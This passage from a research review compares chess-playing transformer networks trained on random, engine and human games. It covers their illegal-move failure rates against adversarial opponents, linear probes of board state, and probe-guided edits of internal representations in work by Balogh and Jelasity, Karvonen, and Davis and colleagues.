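| Random, 10 million | 95.5 | 99.9 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| Engine (Stockfish), 8 million | 96.4 | 99.8 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| Human (Lichess), 16 million | 97.0 | 99.9 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

None of the networks is sound. Their ranking matches the one from the probes, except that two adjacent networks swap places against random moves. It is the opposite of the Othello result, because the networks trained on the large human and engine collections fail least. The three largest collections ranked in the same order when Balogh and Jelasity trained LLaMA networks instead, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain that order.

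Playing style accounts for part of the gap. Against random moves, games with the Lichess network lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. This is probably because a network that imitates purposeful players checkmates a weak opponent sooner. Shorter games give it fewer chances to make a mistake. Per move, the failure rates are about 0.4% and 1.3%, a ratio of three instead of six.

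The ranking also depends on the type of failure counted. Against random moves, actual illegal moves ended 4.9% of games for the Lichess network, 9.3% for the largest random-games network and 12.1% for the engine-trained one, so the random-games network did better than the engine-trained one on this measure. However, illegal moves and false endings together make up only 25.7% of games for the random-games network, while its total is 67.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

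The Lichess network's lead does not seem to come from the different openings. Against a slightly simpler version of the strongest opponent, its failure rate rose from about 39% after familiar openings to 66.7% after 20 random moves and 86.4% after 60. Even the highest of these rates is below the 97.2% for the largest random-games network after openings from its own random games. However, the number of opening moves differs, and there are no results for the random-games network after human openings.

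Balogh and Jelasity write that training on the next move gives a network no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones. They therefore trained a second set of networks to spread probability evenly over the legal options, first over the squares that hold a movable piece and then, for a given piece, over the squares it can move to. The positions still came from human games, but the training targets no longer depended on which moves the players chose.

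With this training, most of the difference between human and random games disappeared. Against random moves, the Lichess network failed in 91.4% of games and the largest random-games network in 87.4%, although 99.98% and 99.85% of their moves, respectively, were legal in ordinary test games. The ordinary Lichess network's lead therefore depended heavily on learning to play like people. These similar failure rates don't prove that the two networks learned the rules equally well, because their games lasted over 130 moves and networks of this kind often broke down beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest training game.

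The same study also contains the opposite ranking. Balogh and Jelasity compared the set of legal moves, W, with the set of moves to which a network gives at least 1%, A:

agreement = |W ∩ A| / |W ∪ A|

In the invented Othello position, the perfect predictor of human play scores 3/10 and the perfect predictor of random play scores 1. In chess, the ordinary networks trained on random games matched the rules more closely than those trained on human or engine games. So training on human games gives better results when the test uses only the network's top-ranked move, but training on random games gives better results when it uses every move above a threshold.

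### Readable information and used information

A shared ranking doesn't show that the predictions depend on the board that the probe reads, because more training could improve the predictions and the probe results separately. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by training some networks to predict the next move and, at the same time, to make the board readable to a linear probe on the last layer.

For the network trained on 500,000 random games, the extra task raised probe accuracy from 84.2% to 98.3%, but the failure rate against random moves stayed at 95.4%. The ordinary Lichess network had lower probe accuracy (97.0%) and failed in only 10.7% of games. Comparing the training data by these two probe scores would therefore give a badly wrong result.

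They also examined the illegal moves that networks made against the opponent that tries to mislead the probe. For the Lichess network, only 19.3% of these moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so the network made about four in five of them even though they were illegal on that board too. (The paper's text describes the 19.3% figure the other way round, but only the description in the table's caption fits the argument.)

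But Balogh and Jelasity's evidence that the decoded board has little influence mainly concerns the last layer, where a network may already have chosen its move. Board information can remain in that layer even if the network only used it in earlier ones. Karvonen, by contrast, edited the board representation in the middle layers of his Lichess models and changed their moves.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) report a similar result in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* for a 12-layer chess network trained on 94 million Lichess games. In almost 500,000 test cases, they edited the network's internal representation to try to erase the piece it was about to move. Before the edit, the network assigned 41.0% of its probability to moves that would be legal without that piece. After an edit along the linear probe's direction, this rose to 88.8%.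 A random edit of the same size left the network's most probable move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect came from the edit's direction, not from disturbing the network.

They repeated the experiment with probes fitted to the features of sparse autoencoders. At its best layer, this kind of probe classified 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinary linear probe. Yet edits based on the autoencoders barely improved on making no edit at all. A probe can therefore read much of the board and still point in directions that hardly affect the predictions. (Even a linear probe on the network's input, before the first layer, scored 78%, so the 88% is less impressive than it looks.)

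Davis and colleagues also ran a kind of compression test on the activations. They collected sets of at least ten move sequences that led to the same board and measured how closely the activations pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The average rose from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 at the last layer, while arbitrary pairs of sequences stayed near 0. They take this as evidence that the network represents the board independently of the moves that led to it.

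The comparison favors high similarity, because sequences that lead to the same board usually share most of their moves and have similar lengths. A stricter control would use sequences of equal length that lead to boards differing by a single piece. The similarity also keeps rising after layer 8, while probe accuracy falls from 95% to 93 or 94%. The later layers may be converging on the same next move more than on the same board.

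Probing and editing can also work best at different layers. The January preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports that editing works best at earlier layers than probing does, and concludes that probe accuracy can't predict the success of edits. The published version omits this from its list of contributions. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, the difference is small but in the same direction, with edits most successful at layer 5 and probe scores highest at layer 6. In Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* finds that networks use the linear board information only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

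Comparing each model at its best probing layer may miss the layer that matters for its predictions. A researcher could edit the board at every layer of Li and colleagues' two Othello models and use Davis and colleagues' measure, the total probability on moves that are legal on the edited board. Unlike a count of allowed moves, this total needs no threshold and doesn't penalise the championship model for concentrating probability on a few good moves. The researcher would still need a baseline without edits for each model, because the championship model gives some probability to illegal moves even on an unedited board.
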